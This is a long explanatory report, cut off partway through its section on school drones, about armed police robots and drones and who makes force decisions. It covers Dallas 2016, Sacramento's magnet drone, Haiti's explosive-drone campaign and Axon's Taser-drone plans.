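# Armed police robots and human control over the use of force

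## What is an armed police robot, and who decides when it uses force?

A police robot is a ground vehicle, legged machine or drone that police send where they cannot easily go or prefer not to go. An armed police robot carries something that can injure or kill, such as an explosive charge, a chemical irritant, an electroshock device or a firearm. Most of these machines work by remote operation, in which a person at a distance, the operator, steers the robot by radio, watches its video on a screen and triggers any weapon it carries.

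Much of the look of police robots comes from bomb disposal, where a tracked vehicle with a gripper can handle a suspicious package while officers stay behind cover. Police have since used such robots to deal with hostage-takers, chemical spills and armed people behind locked doors. Isaacs, Friedman and Heydari, in *Regulating Police Robots*, call the arming of police robots "rare but not unprecedented", and the usual American example is the killing of a gunman in Dallas in 2016. A few states restrict weapons on drones, but there is very little law specific to ground robots. Guariglia (2026), in *Four Things a Bill Prohibiting Weaponized Police Drones and Robots Must Do*, written for the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital-rights campaign group, slightly overstates this gap when he says Americans are discovering they have no laws to protect them from armed police machines.

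### The machines

*Remote Controlled Robots* (2026), a New York City Police Department policy, covers three unarmed machines. The PackBot is shaped like a classic bomb-disposal robot, with a low tracked body about three feet long and a jointed arm that lifts up to 44 pounds. It weighs 58 pounds, climbs stairs and reaches about 5.8 miles per hour, a jogging pace. The Avatar, also on tracks, weighs 25 pounds, stands six inches high and works up to about 300 metres from its operator. Digidog, the department's name for a Boston Dynamics robot, walks on four legs. It is two feet tall and four feet long, weighs 70 pounds and moves at up to 3.5 miles per hour. Boston Dynamics sells this type as Spot, and Seattle's bomb squad bought one for $360,000 with a federal grant, according to TechSpot's *Seattle police bomb squad buys $360,000 Spot robot dog* (2026).

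Some robots are small enough to throw through a window. The TRM, from the Polish research institute Łukasiewicz – PIAP, weighs 1.5 kilograms and is about as long as a shoe. The Polish news site Defence24 reported in 2017 that an officer can throw it 15 to 20 metres and that it survives a nine-metre fall onto a hard surface. The trade site Army Recognition gives its radio range as 100 to 350 metres in the open but only 30 to 100 metres inside buildings, where police are most likely to want it.

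Drones are faster than any of these, and their operators can be much further away. Since 2018 police in Chula Vista, California, have launched camera drones from the roof of their headquarters in response to emergency calls. Isaacs and colleagues cite the department's own figures, which show that drones reach life-threatening calls in 3.9 minutes on average, compared with 6.3 minutes for officers on the ground. The operator sits in an operations centre and may have the only view of the incident for the first few minutes.

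In this field, "robot" covers drones as well as ground vehicles. *Police Robots*, a model set of rules from the Policing Project, a research centre at New York University, also uses the word this way. When the difference matters, it is usually because a drone can get close to a person much sooner.

### What makes a robot armed

A robot's payload is whatever it carries for a task. Most payloads, such as cameras, grippers and gas detectors, are harmless, but it is hard to decide which ones make the robot a weapon because an ordinary tool can also injure someone. The Policing Project's *Force* therefore counts three things as robotic force: fitting a robot with a weapon for use against a person, using the robot or anything on it in a way reasonably likely to kill or injure, and using it to threaten someone physically.

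San Francisco shows why the wider definition is needed. In its *San Francisco Police Issue Statement Regarding the Use of Remote-Controlled Robots* (2022), the city's police department said that it owned no robots "outfitted with lethal force options" and had no plans to put firearms on them. It also said that, in extreme circumstances, its robots could carry an explosive charge to break into a building and "incapacitate or disorient" a dangerous person inside, and it acknowledged that such a charge could kill. The two statements are consistent because the robots were bomb-disposal machines that would have become weapons only when someone loaded the charge. The city withdrew its approval within days, after a public outcry.

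Makers of thrown robots advertise stun grenades, which disorient people with a flash and a bang, more openly than any other payload. Łukasiewicz – PIAP's *TRM robots assist officers in France and Israel* (2020) announced the supply to officers in both countries of robots that carry and launch these grenades. The newest TRM can also set off smoke and tear-gas grenades while its operator stays hidden, as Spider's Web's *Przetrwa rzut z drugiego piętra i odpali granat* (2026) reported. In the United States, ReconRobotics has worked with a grenade maker on adding a stun grenade to its own thrown robot, according to Rovery's *ReconRobotics enhances Throwbot 2 with stun grenade*.

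Police outside the United States have used robots with other payloads: pepper spray, tear gas and paintballs. A PackBot with a Taser, an electroshock weapon that fires darts, dates from 2007, and *On effective human robot interaction based on recognition and association* (2018) gives its range as 10.6 metres. Axon, which makes the Taser, announced a Taser drone in 2022 and then paused the work. Isaacs and colleagues add that Axon later bought a firm whose drones can carry a "sound distraction system", which emits five blasts of 165 decibels, compared with about 140 for a handgun shot. Ghost Robotics has demonstrated a robot with a firearm.

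Police call most of these weapons "less lethal". The College of Policing, which sets police standards in England and Wales, defines such weapons in *Use of force, firearms and less lethal weapons* (2013) as those meant to stop a threat without substantial risk of death or serious injury, and accepts that they will sometimes kill. It attributes the lower risk to the whole system, which includes the launch platform, sights, ammunition and training, and any significant change to that system needs fresh government approval. Mounting a handheld Taser under a drone changes both the platform and the sights, so on the College's reasoning, the handheld Taser's safety record does not automatically apply to the drone-mounted version.

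### How much the machine does by itself

Isaacs and colleagues describe a range of control modes, which differ in how much the robot does on its own. In remote operation, the least autonomous, the robot moves only as the operator steers it. With assisted steering, the operator still drives, but the robot will, for instance, stop before hitting a wall or automatically close its gripper around an object. Under supervisory control, the operator sends the robot to a place, watches its progress and overrides it when necessary. Under executive control, the operator sets only a general goal, such as patrolling a car park, and the robot does the rest. A single robot can work in several of these modes on the same day.

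Steering and firing are separate functions, so a drone that finds its own way down a corridor is still a remotely operated weapon if a person picks the target and triggers the shot. An autonomous weapon selects and attacks a target without a person choosing that target. The dispute over such weapons is mainly military. Since 2012, the US Department of Defense has required that commanders and operators be able to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". *Regulating human control over autonomous systems* (2020) treats this phrase as arguably the first official reference to human control. In November 2026, states meeting in Geneva failed to open treaty negotiations, according to Løvold (2026) in *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons*.

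Most armed police robots are at the other end of the range, where a person fires the weapon. Human control here means that an informed person decides on each use of force, can stop it and can be held to account for it. An operator who has a poor picture of the scene and is following an order from above might meet none of those conditions, even while pressing every button. Operators can also run short of attention when the robots have no autonomy, since one TRM control panel can run three robots at once, according to Defence24.

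### The ordinary decision to use force

When no robot is involved, one officer makes most of the decision. The Police Executive Research Forum's *Critical Decision-Making Model* (2018), a training course from an American policing organisation, divides the decision into five steps and opens with an example in which an anonymous caller reports an agitated person who may have a baseball bat. The officer first collects information, from the dispatcher on the way and then from people at the scene. The officer then assesses whether the person has the means, opportunity and intent to hurt someone. Someone holding a bat for self-protection poses a different danger from someone swinging one. Next, the officer considers what the law and department policy allow, chooses among the options, which often include waiting, then acts and reassesses the situation.

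The officer returns to the first step whenever something changes, and in an emergency may go through all the steps in a moment. The Forum adapted its course from a British scheme, and the College of Policing's *National decision model* concedes that fast incidents may not allow separate steps. Even then, two people are in contact. The officer warns the person if there is time, and learns something from the answer or the silence. The Forum teaches that what the person tells the officer will often be the best source of information. Afterwards the same officer has to explain the choice to supervisors, to investigators and perhaps to a court.

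British rules are strict about leaving the decision to shoot with the officer at the scene. The College of Policing makes each firearms officer personally accountable for shooting and for not shooting. A commander may authorise a shot in only two situations. The first is when the commander has decisive information about an immediate threat to life but cannot pass it on because of time, the law or the secrecy of the source. The second is a hostage siege in which shooting is absolutely necessary to save life. Even then, the authorisation is not an order. The officer still weighs it against what they can see, and both officer and commander must later justify what they did. The College also rejects authorising a shot in advance to take effect automatically once a condition is met, because officers might misread the condition or miss a later change to it, and someone could die.

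### The same decision through a robot

Isaacs and colleagues point out that force policies generally assume an officer who is at the scene and may be in danger. That assumption no longer holds when police use a robot. The decision to use force is also split into separate roles, and seeing the person, interpreting the picture, authorising force, triggering the weapon and being in a position to stop it may fall to five people or to one.

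The New York Police Department (NYPD) uses unarmed robots under human control. Officers who want a robot ask one of two specialist units, and a supervisor from that unit decides whether its use is appropriate. A trained operator then drives it from a rugged tablet with a joystick or hand controller, using live video and thermal cameras, and can talk to people nearby through two-way audio. A log records the operator and the person who gave permission. The NYPD bans weapons on these robots and doesn't allow their use for crowd control, routine patrol or immobilising a suspect.

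*Seeing* is already limited at this stage. The department says such machines commonly have restricted camera angles, poor lighting and trouble with video transmission. It partly compensates by keeping the operator at the scene, where they can still hear a shout or speak to a colleague who knows the building. Operator presence means how close the operator is to the scene and how much they can perceive directly. The operator has far less of it in Chula Vista's arrangement.

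Even clear video from a robot can be interpreted in different ways. In June 2026 sheriff's deputies in Sacramento County, California, surrounded a house and sent in a drone, which found a wanted man in the corner of a garage with a knife in his hand. According to CBS News' *Sacramento County deputies use drone to disarm suspect in standoff*, deputies thought he was either playing dead or lying in wait. They attached a strong magnet to the drone, pulled the knife away and arrested him safely. Bindman's *Calif. officers attach magnet to drone, disarm suspect inside home* described the man in the video as apparently unconscious. These interpretations call for different responses, because an unconscious man needs a medic, while a man lying in wait is a threat. The difference did little harm when the drone carried a magnet. If it had carried a Taser, the justification for using force would have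 depended on how the operator interpreted the video, and a court would want to see what the operator saw. The NYPD keeps no video from its robots, which protects privacy during an unarmed search but would leave a serious gap in the evidence if the robot were armed.

*Authorising* covers two permissions. The first allows the robot to go in, and it is the only one the New York supervisor grants. The second allows a weapon to be used, and the power to give it is called firing authority. San Francisco's police department reserved that power for its chief, one assistant chief and one deputy chief. The British rule is nearly the opposite, leaving the choice with the armed officer unless a commander knows something the officer cannot. The case for the British rule is weaker when a robot is used, because the operator may have no better view than a commander watching the same video. But this does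 not clearly strengthen the case for giving the decision to a chief, who may be hearing about the situation by telephone.

The person who triggers the weapon may therefore be acting on someone else's judgment, made minutes earlier. The College's objection to approval in advance applies here. If the man in the garage drops the knife after the chief has said yes, the operator needs to know whether the permission still stands, and needs to be free to refuse. San Francisco's statement named who could approve an explosive charge but did not mention the operator's own discretion.

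An officer at the scene has the clearest advantage in *stopping*, because lowering a gun takes no equipment. With a robot, the video has to arrive, the operator has to notice the change, and the command has to travel back. The total delay between the event and the robot's response is called latency. Even without a delay, nobody can recall a grenade or a breaching charge after it has gone off. The connection may also fail completely, which is called link loss. The NYPD lists signal loss as one reason its robots may fall over, and if the robot is unarmed, the likely result is a damaged robot or a bruised bystander. If the robot is armed, somebody has to decide beforehand whether the weapon locks when the link drops or carries out the last command it received.

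## Where have police used robots to apply force, and who made the decision?

### Dallas, July 2016

On the night of 7 July 2016, police in Dallas, Texas, were watching over a protest against police shootings when Micah Johnson, a 25-year-old Army reservist, began firing at them. He killed four Dallas officers and one regional transit police officer. James (2016), in *An Apparent First in U.S. Law Enforcement Use of Unmanned Ground Vehicles*, a briefing for the US Congress, reported that seven officers were wounded, while DW's *Dallas police defend use of robot-bomb* (2016) reported that nine officers and two civilians were.

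After a gun battle of about 45 minutes, police had Johnson cornered at El Centro College, a downtown community college. CNN's *How robot, explosives took out Dallas sniper in unprecedented way* (2016) places him on the second floor, but KERA News' *Dallas Officers Who Killed July 7 Gunman Face No Charges* places him in the parking garage. Police negotiators were at the other end of a 44-foot hallway, from which investigators later collected 118 shell casings, according to CBS News' *Officers Who Killed Dallas Police Ambush Sniper Will Not Face Charges*.

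The telephone talks lasted about two hours. David Brown, the police chief, said afterwards that Johnson lied, laughed, sang, asked how many officers he had shot and said he wanted to kill more. According to James, Johnson also talked about explosives that officers would eventually find, and said that "the end is coming". The Texas Tribune (2016) reported that the negotiations then broke down into another exchange of gunfire.

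Brown told his tactical team to find a way to stop Johnson without putting another officer in the line of fire, then went to brief the public. When he came back, the team had a plan, which he said took them 15 or 20 minutes. Their bomb-disposal robot would carry a pound of C-4, a plastic explosive, to a wall close to Johnson, and police would set it off from a distance. Brown asked how much explosive they were using and told them not to bring the building down. "That was the extent of my guidance," he said, as NDTV reported. He then approved the plan.

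The robot was a Remotec Andros Mark V-A1, a 790-pound machine on treads with a zoom camera, two-way communication and a long arm. Its operator drove it up to a brick wall with Johnson on the other side. The explosion killed Johnson and caused only minor damage to the robot's arm. Texas and national experts told the Texas Tribune that no American police force had killed anyone with a robot before.

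The Dallas Observer's *7 Years After the July 7 Police Attacks in Dallas* (2023) describes body camera footage of some of the preparation, in which officers discuss having a second robot ready in case the chosen one "goes down again". "Again" suggests that the robot had already failed at least once. If so, the officers were about to load a bomb onto a machine they did not fully trust to reach its destination. Nobody has explained publicly what they would have done if it had stopped halfway with the charge on its arm.

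### Who saw, who authorised and who triggered

Brown, who authorised the killing in Dallas, is the only one of the police involved to have been publicly named for his role. He never tried to shift responsibility for the decision to anyone else. "This wasn't an ethical dilemma, for me," he told CNN, adding that he would do it again to save his officers.

It is much less clear who was watching Johnson in the last minutes. The negotiators had listened to him for two hours. The operator presumably had the robot's video, but the robot ended up behind a wall that would have blocked its camera's view of him. Brown has described asking about the size of the charge, but in the main accounts he does not describe looking at any video before he gave his approval. Those accounts also do not name the person who drove the robot or the person who set off the charge, who may have been the same officer.

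The main accounts also don't say whether anyone told Johnson he had one more chance to surrender, or whether the officer with the trigger was free to hold off if Johnson had put down his rifle. A last warning may have been pointless or dangerous because Johnson had been shooting, but someone could have given it by telephone. Under the British rules, the officer would have had to weigh the chief's authorisation against what they could see for themselves, which in Dallas may have been very little.

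Brown justified the bomb on the grounds that any attempt to arrest or shoot Johnson would be too dangerous, according to Police Magazine's *Dallas Chief Details Why Gunman was Killed with Bomb, Dismisses Critics* (2016). This is a serious argument, because Johnson had killed five people, had military training and was firing down a hallway that officers would have had to cross.

Some critics said the police should have waited, since Johnson was barricaded and away from the public. Joe Pappalardo, then editor of the Dallas Observer, answered that Johnson's talk of bombs meant any officer near him was in danger for as long as the standoff lasted. That is a good reason to keep officers back, but a weaker reason to kill him at that moment. If he had planted bombs elsewhere in the city, he was also the person who knew where they were. Police later found evidence at his home that he had practised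 with explosives, according to the Las Vegas Review-Journal's *Dallas shooting suspect had prepared larger assault on law enforcement, police say*. Brown did not have that evidence when he approved the plan, so it cannot count in favour of his decision.

Johnson had also written letters on a wall in his own blood, which Brown took as a sign that he was wounded. A wounded man may weaken if police wait, or he may make a last attack.

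Police had possibilities besides waiting, arresting and shooting. Both CNN and James noted that police already used robots to deliver stun grenades, and James added smoke and tear gas. The robot that carried a pound of C-4 to Johnson's wall could presumably have carried something less deadly. Gas might have failed, and a failed attempt might have led Johnson to charge at the officers. But in his published explanations, Brown compares the bomb with sending officers in, not with sending the same robot in with a different payload. The missing comparison matters for substitution, the use of a robot's weapon in place of more dangerous force. The bomb clearly spared officers the risk of an assault, but whether it reduced the harm to Johnson depends on an alternative that nobody has discussed in public.

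### The training records and the closed file

Dallas police had apparently never prepared to use their robot as a weapon. The records site MuckRock asked the department for all its training material on the robot and received twelve pages, which it described in *Dallas Police release training materials regarding its now infamous bomb robot*. The only training material in those pages was a seven-slide presentation from April 2003, which did not cover using the robot as a weapon.

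The other pages included screenshots from social media, which indicated that the department had acquired the robot in May 2016, two months before the attack. CNN reported that the department bought it in 2008 for $151,000. Either way, the slides were made years before the department owned the robot. Police may have had other, unreleased material, but Brown called the plan "improvised", and the slides are consistent with that.

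In January 2018, a year and a half after the killing, a grand jury declined to charge the officers. The district attorney, Faith Johnson, who was not related to the gunman, presented the case because a grand jury has to examine every police shooting. Governing's *The Rising Call for Regulating Police Robots* overstates the outcome by describing it as a ruling that the killing was justified. The jurors did not publish reasons, and they did not have to decide whether the bomb was the best option, whether the chief should have waited or whether a department should be allowed to improvise a weapon in 20 minutes.

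The police kept the evidence that might answer those questions. The Associated Press and other news organisations asked for the autopsy, ballistics reports, emergency calls, surveillance video and negotiation transcripts, but the department refused because the investigation was still open. When it ended, the district attorney's office returned all the material to the department. According to CBS News, little more was known by then about the decision to use the robot. Brown had written about it in his autobiography, but said he had deliberately not looked at the investigative file while writing.

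Silverman (2016), in *Dallas Police Records on Robot Bomb*, asked the police department for the robot's own video on 11 July, three days after the killing. The department charged the journalist $3.55 and sent him scanned incident reports. He replied that these had nothing to do with the video, and the department answered that it had posted his information on 9 September. The correspondence does not show that he received a recording or that the robot made one.

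### Why Dallas remained an exception

In 2016 many people expected other departments to copy Dallas. James collected the arguments for Congress. Some police officials worried about the precedent, and some experts thought that officers would use deadly force more readily if doing so put them in no danger. Others thought the circumstances so unusual that few departments would face them. One expert compared the robot with a sniper's rifle, which also kills from a distance, and another said that anything justifying lethal force justifies it "in essentially every form".

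Those who doubted that there would be a wave of robot killings have so far been right. Looking back after seven years, the Dallas Observer found that the fears had largely not come true, though San Francisco's supervisors had briefly approved the same tactic. It said cost was part of the reason, since two nearby cities had paid between $160,000 and $280,000 for their robots.

Money can only partly explain why police have not used the Dallas tactic more often. According to James, the Pentagon transferred 479 bomb-disposal robots to police agencies between 2006 and 2014, so hundreds of departments already had a suitable machine, and the Dallas robot still worked after the explosion. Two better explanations are probably that such standoffs are rare and that, after the attention Dallas received, any chief who repeated the tactic could expect a national argument about it. Dallas police told the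 Observer in 2023 that they were keeping the option.

### Taking a weapon away

Robots have more often ended a standoff without hurting anyone. Governing reported that a robot took a gun away from an armed suspect in Los Angeles County in 2016. The robot used a claw meant for handling suspicious packages.

In June 2026, police in Sacramento County used a drone with a magnet under it to remove a man's knife. Schneier (2026), in *Robot Police Officers*, called this "one small step towards robot police officers". A video the sheriff's office posted on Instagram shows an officer in video goggles flying the drone. According to the post, the man had not responded to negotiators before the drone went in.

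Several readers of Schneier's blog pointed out that the man's arm did not move as the drone approached, and one thought that tensing his hand would have defeated the magnet. They were judging from a short edited video, but the objection is reasonable. The method probably worked only because the man did not resist.

That limits what we can conclude from these disarmings about robots as weapons. They show that a robot can give police more time. An officer who reaches for a suspect's gun has to be close enough for the suspect to shoot, but a robot can approach slowly, fail and try again. If the attempt goes wrong, police lose some equipment but are otherwise roughly where they started. An operator who makes a mistake with a bomb or a Taser can't simply try again, because the mistake has already injured someone.

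### Gas, weight and explosives

In Lubbock, Texas, in 2024, police used a robot to spray tear gas into a room where a suspect had barricaded himself. After he fled the room, the operators drove the robot on top of him and pinned him down, according to Governing.

Releasing the gas and pinning the man were different kinds of force. Someone had chosen and loaded the gas beforehand, so a commander had an obvious moment to approve or refuse its use. For the pinning, the operators used the weight of the robot itself on a man who had just started to run, and they probably had seconds to decide. Permission to release gas does not obviously cover driving a robot onto a person, who may be choking and unable to get out of its way. Both actions count as robotic force under the Policing Project's definition, but a policy that covered only attached weapons would not have applied to the pinning.

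The danger also depends heavily on the robot. New York's police are not allowed to use even their light robots to immobilise a suspect, and a robot like the one used in Dallas weighs more than ten times as much as the heaviest of those. Its operator cannot feel how hard it is pressing, and may not hear the person underneath say they cannot breathe.

Maine's state police used a robot to place an explosive charge at a house in 2018, during a standoff with an armed man, who survived. This case is harder to classify than Dallas because police use explosives to open buildings as well as to attack people. The charge's likely effect is a better guide than its label. A charge that opens a wall is a tool for getting in if the room is empty, but it is force against a person if police have good reason to think that someone is close enough for the blast or debris to injure them. A robot's camera may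 give police only a rough idea of where that person is.

### Haiti's explosive drones

Explosive drones have killed more than a thousand people in Haiti since March 2025, far more than died in any of the American cases. Gangs control large parts of the capital, Port-au-Prince, and the police have been unable to drive them out. In March 2025 the prime minister, Alix Didier Fils-Aimé, set up a task force that began attacking gangs with explosive drones, with help from foreign military contractors, according to the UN's *Final report of the Panel of Experts on Haiti* (2025). The drones are quadcopters with explosives strapped to them, and the task force often uses them in densely populated districts, as Reuters' *Hundreds killed in Haiti drone strikes including 60 civilians* (2026) reported.

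In the fullest count of the dead, the campaign group Human Rights Watch found that drone operations in Haiti killed at least 1,243 people and injured 738 between 1 March 2025 and 21 January 2026, according to the Associated Press. The dead included 17 children, and 43 adults who reportedly belonged to no criminal group. One operation alone killed 57 people. Attacks rose from 29 between August and October 2025 to 57 between November and late January, according to IntelliNews' *Haiti security forces killed over 1,200 people with drones in ten months*. The mother of a six-year-old girl killed in one strike told the researchers that innocent people live and raise their children in the areas where the gangs are.

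Drones are only part of the violence by Haiti's security forces. The Miami Herald reported United Nations figures for almost the same ten months, which attribute at least 3,497 deaths to operations against gangs and at least 1,424 to the gangs themselves. If the UN figures are roughly compatible with the count of drone deaths, drones caused about a third of the deaths in security operations.

From July to September 2026, at least 514 people died and 235 were injured in Haiti during security force operations, some of them supported by a private military company, according to Xinhua's *UN documents 4,595 deaths from armed violence in Haiti* (2026). More than 16 per cent of the victims, or about 120 people, had no gang ties, according to a UN News report in Global Issues' *Haiti* (2026). The same report mentions at least four people killed by explosive drones, two of them children, and ten injured.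 These figures directly follow the share of victims without gang ties, so they probably count only bystanders rather than everyone drones killed that quarter, and they do not show that drone strikes had nearly stopped.

All of these figures depend on someone deciding who was a gang member, which is difficult after an explosion in a crowded neighbourhood, especially when gangs recruit children by force. In Human Rights Watch's figures, about five per cent of the people killed by drones had no reported gang ties. The UN's figure of 16 per cent also includes injuries and ground operations, so the difference does not show that drones are more precise than officers with rifles.

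Another warning sign is that the dead outnumber the injured in Haiti's security operations, whereas most violence with guns and explosives injures more people than it kills. The *Interim report of the Panel of Experts on Haiti* (2026) found the same pattern among civilians throughout 2025 and said it raised serious concerns about the use of lethal force. The pattern may be partly due to injured people in gang areas not being counted because they avoid hospitals or cannot reach them.

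### Who commands the task force

The chain of command in Haiti starts with the prime minister but is unclear below him. He told United Nations assessors that the task force was made up of private military and security companies. The UN panel, citing a senior government official, wrote that it consists of police and army officers as well as contractors. JURIST's *Drone strikes put Haiti civilians at risk, rights group says* reported in March 2026 that the international community had received no information about the task force's mandate or membership.

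The best-known contractor is Vectus Global, owned by Erik Prince, a former US Navy SEAL. According to IntelliNews, Vectus sent nearly 200 people to Haiti under a one-year contract, and the task force is outside the normal oversight of the national police. The Small Wars Journal (2026) reported that the UN's political office in Haiti (BINUH) also attributes the drone attacks to the task force and says the task force operates with Vectus's support. "Support" could mean supplying drones, training Haitian pilots, choosing targets or flying the drones into them. Vectus's degree of responsibility would be very different in each case, and the published accounts do not show which applies.

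The task force had poor relations with the regular police from the start. In 2025 many people told the UN panel that the two did not coordinate their operations, which the panel linked to a wider quarrel between the prime minister and the police leadership. The head of the police lost his post that August. By early 2026 the panel saw closer cooperation, but it also reported that explosive drones had struck near humanitarian workers who had told the police where they were. The warning had not reached those operating the drones, who could not rely on video alone to avoid the workers.

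Explosive weapons have also killed police. In August 2025, an explosive drone went off by accident at a police tactical team's base and killed two officers. In San Francisco in 2011, a police robot dropped some old grenades and ran over them, but none went off, according to Governing. Robots can keep officers away from a gunman, but officers still face danger because somebody has to store and handle the explosives.

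In March 2026 the panel reported that the drones, together with ground operations and armed residents, had slowed the gangs' advance in the capital, and that gang leaders had become more cautious and stopped appearing in public. But security forces had not fully retaken any gang-held territory, and the top leaders were all still free. Gangs had also used the civilian casualties to strengthen their hold on residents, in some cases by paying for funerals and medical care. The strikes have continued. In July the secretary-general of the United Nations (2026) reported several more air operations, supported by a foreign military company, in Port-au-Prince and the rural Artibonite region.

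### Where policing becomes military action

In Haiti, police, soldiers and contractors all belong to the same task force, so the reason for attacking someone is a more useful way to distinguish police use of force from military use of force than who is flying the drone. In a war, soldiers may generally attack enemy fighters because they are enemy fighters, even when those fighters are asleep, but police may use lethal force only because of what a person is doing or is about to do. The UN panel applied this policing standard to Haiti and wrote that the security forces may kill only when it is strictly unavoidable to protect life.

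By that standard, the most important fact about the people killed by drones in Haiti is whether they were threatening anyone when they died, and the usual way of counting the dead leaves this out. Sorting victims into gang members and others shows how many bystanders the drones killed, but not how many of the remaining 1,183 people in Human Rights Watch's count were a threat at the time. Some were probably shooting at police or residents. Others may have been eating or running away, and policing rules would protect them even if they had committed terrible crimes the day before.

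The Dallas case was still policing rather than war, because the target was one identified man, Johnson, who had just killed five people and was still shooting. *Theorizing the advent of weaponized drones as techniques of domestic paramilitary policing* (2019) treats the case as an example of military technology that is tested abroad and then adopted by police forces that increasingly resemble armies. The tactic does look military, but the robot belonged to the bomb squad, and the officers apparently thought of using it as a weapon only that night. They took up the military idea of killing someone with a remotely delivered bomb, without any of the planning, training or rules that an army would normally have for it.

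In the occupied West Bank, soldiers do a job that elsewhere belongs to riot police. In 2022 Israel's army installed remotely operated launchers in the city of Hebron and above the al-Aroub refugee camp. They fire tear gas, stun grenades and sponge-tipped bullets at protesters, and use software to track a target. Unlike ground robots or drones, the launchers are fixed in place, so the people living beneath them are always within range. Soldiers need only decide to fire them, whereas police in Dallas first had to decide to send a robot in. Less-lethal ammunition also makes it easier for soldiers to decide to fire often. Some drones for American schools raise a similar issue, because they too are in place before an incident begins.

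### Distance, time, alternatives and records

In the American cases, police were near the scene even though the robots were operated remotely. In Dallas, they were in the same building as Johnson and could hear his shots. In Sacramento, deputies had surrounded the house. If the video had failed, somebody nearby could still have listened, shouted or telephoned. A Haitian drone crew may be attacking a district that police cannot safely enter, in which case the crew has nobody nearby to correct a mistaken reading of the video or to help the injured afterwards.

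The time available for each decision is harder to compare, because a long standoff can still end in a rushed decision. The talks with Johnson lasted about two hours, but the plan to kill him took 20 minutes at most, possibly because he had resumed shooting. Police could have chosen the weapon years earlier, when they had time to consider the blast, bystanders and what to do if the robot broke down. Lubbock's operators had perhaps a few seconds before they drove the robot onto the fleeing man. In Haiti, the task force can use drones in planned operations, so it should usually have time to check who else is present, and haste does not obviously excuse the casualties among residents. BINUH counted at least 39 residents, including children, among the victims of drone strikes between July and September 2025, as it reported in *Gang violence in Haiti continues to spread beyond the capital*.

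The police also had different alternatives in each case. Sacramento's deputies chose about the mildest thing a drone could do, and they could have tried something else if that failed. Dallas police had several other options, all risky and some apparently never discussed in public. Haiti's government can argue that it has fewer options because its police are short of staff and sending them into gang territory is dangerous. Eight members of the security forces were killed during operations in the same three months of 2025, according to BINUH's *Quarterly Report on the Human Rights Situation in Haiti* (2026). That argument supports using drones against gunmen who are attacking people, but it is much weaker for strikes in crowded streets, where a mistake is most likely to harm the residents the operation is supposed to protect.

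The public has seen the most evidence from Sacramento, the case in which the least went wrong. The sheriff there published the drone video with a soundtrack. Dallas police hold the evidence from a criminal investigation into a man's death and refused to release most of it while the case was open. In Haiti, a police spokesperson did not respond when the Associated Press asked about more than 1,200 deaths. Departments prefer to publish their successes, so other police forces learn about armed robots mainly from incidents that make the department involved look good. They have little chance to study what a chief saw before he approved a bomb, or why a drone pilot mistook a child's home for a target.

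## What do the drones placed in American schools show about remote force?

### Axon's Taser drone

Police in Dallas had to bring a robot to the gunman, but in June 2022 Axon, which makes the Taser, proposed keeping armed drones inside schools, ready for an attack. Less than ten days earlier, a gunman had killed 19 children and two teachers at an elementary school in Uvalde, Texas, where police waited more than an hour before entering the classroom.

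Police Magazine's *Axon Developing TASER Drone for Active Shooter Response* (2022) described the company's plan for a remote operator to make every decision to use force, after agreeing to take "legal and moral responsibility" for it. Targeting software would help the operator aim the Taser. Axon expected a working prototype in 2023 and a finished system in 2024.

Rick Smith, Axon's chief executive, had imagined a faster version in his 2019 book *The End of Killing*, according to The Markup's *Axon's Ethics Board Resigned Over Taser-Armed Drones*. Software listening for gunshots would release a drone within a second, and software on the drone would look for muzzle flashes. Police would fire the Taser remotely within two seconds of the gunfire. A person would still press the button, but would have time to do little more than accept the software's choice of target.

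Axon's ethics board of 12 academics, lawyers, activists and former police officials had spent more than a year on a proposed trial of Taser drones, and a few weeks before the announcement a majority advised against it. The board had never considered using the drones against school shooters. Barry Friedman, its chair, said he had begged Smith not to publicise the plan without consulting it. Within a week of the announcement nine of the 12 had resigned, saying that the drone had "no realistic chance of solving the mass shooting problem", as *Ethics Team Scuttles Taser Drone* reported. Axon paused the project.

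The former members explained their objections more fully in January 2023. They thought police might use force more often if they saw their targets on a screen and shared the decision with a team. They also worried about misuse, about injuries and deaths from the Taser, and about the surveillance that schools would need to detect gunshots. They recommended that a human make every decision to use force, that the drones meet set standards of accuracy and safety, and that local lawmakers approve the drones first. Most of their objections would apply equally to a police drone in a private house.

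Axon did not give up the idea. In April 2023 it said that less-lethal weapons on robots were "still in early concept" but could improve public safety. That July it bought Sky-Hero, the Belgian maker of the drones with the sound distraction system. Campus Safety Magazine's *Latest In* noted that it later bought Dedrone, a drone-security company. Axon also estimated that a drone could have replaced lethal force in 57 per cent of the fatal police shootings in a Washington Post database, but it did not share its analysis when The Markup asked. In September 2023 it said that it had no Taser drone for sale, and it does not appear to have released one since.

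### Campus Guardian Angel

Another company did put armed drones into schools. Mithril Defense, based in Austin, Texas, calls its system Campus Guardian Angel and often trades under that name. Justin Marston, an entrepreneur, and Bill King, a retired Navy SEAL, founded it in 2023. Marston got the idea from the small drones that Ukrainian soldiers use to attack Russian soldiers, and wondered whether a less deadly version could have saved lives in Uvalde.

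In July 2026, The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Schools are adding pepper-spraying drones to help combat active shooters* counted at least nine schools due to have the system: three in Florida, five in Georgia and one in Colorado. Florida paid $557,000 for the systems at Deltona High School, Boyd H. Anderson High School and Godby High School. Georgia approved about $500,000 but had not yet chosen the schools. The Colorado school, John Adams Academy, is paying for its own system. Florida has since approved another $564,000, and WTXL's *Thousands of Florida students head back to school with drones on campus* reported that three more districts will join.

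Deltona, near Orlando, was the first school to install the drones. It has 13 boxes of three drones each, in places such as the auditorium, cafeteria and gym. The Volusia Sheriff's Office promised in *Volusia County Schools selected for pilot program using drone tech* (November 2025) that the drones could reach any point on a campus in as little as 15 seconds. But a company employee told WTXL in August that the first installation at Deltona was not meant to protect the entire school. If an attack starts in an uncovered wing, the drones may take longer or not get there at all.

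Schools can lease the system for about 50 cents per square foot a year, or buy the equipment and pay about 25 cents, according to *Drones to Stop School Shootings* (Blad, 2026). The company puts the cost at about $8 per student a month, or $96 a year. That is almost five times the $20 that an education finance professor calculated from figures The Washington Times (2025) gave her. She compared that with $220 per student for a full-time security officer. The drones still look cheaper at $96, but the comparison is misleading if a school needs both, and Marston himself says that schools with drones will still need officers.

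### From alarm to handover

A response begins when a teacher presses a panic button or uses an app. An AI camera that detects a weapon can also raise the alarm, according to DroneXL's *Mithril Defense Puts Pepper-Gel Drones in High School Hallways* (2026), which drew on Wall Street Journal reporting. Von Quednow reported in *Drones are the latest buzzy tech aimed at stopping a school shooting* that an AI security system in Baltimore County, Maryland, mistakenly flagged a student's empty bag of chips as a possible gun in October 2025. A Campus Guardian Angel pilot would have to catch such a mistake before using force.

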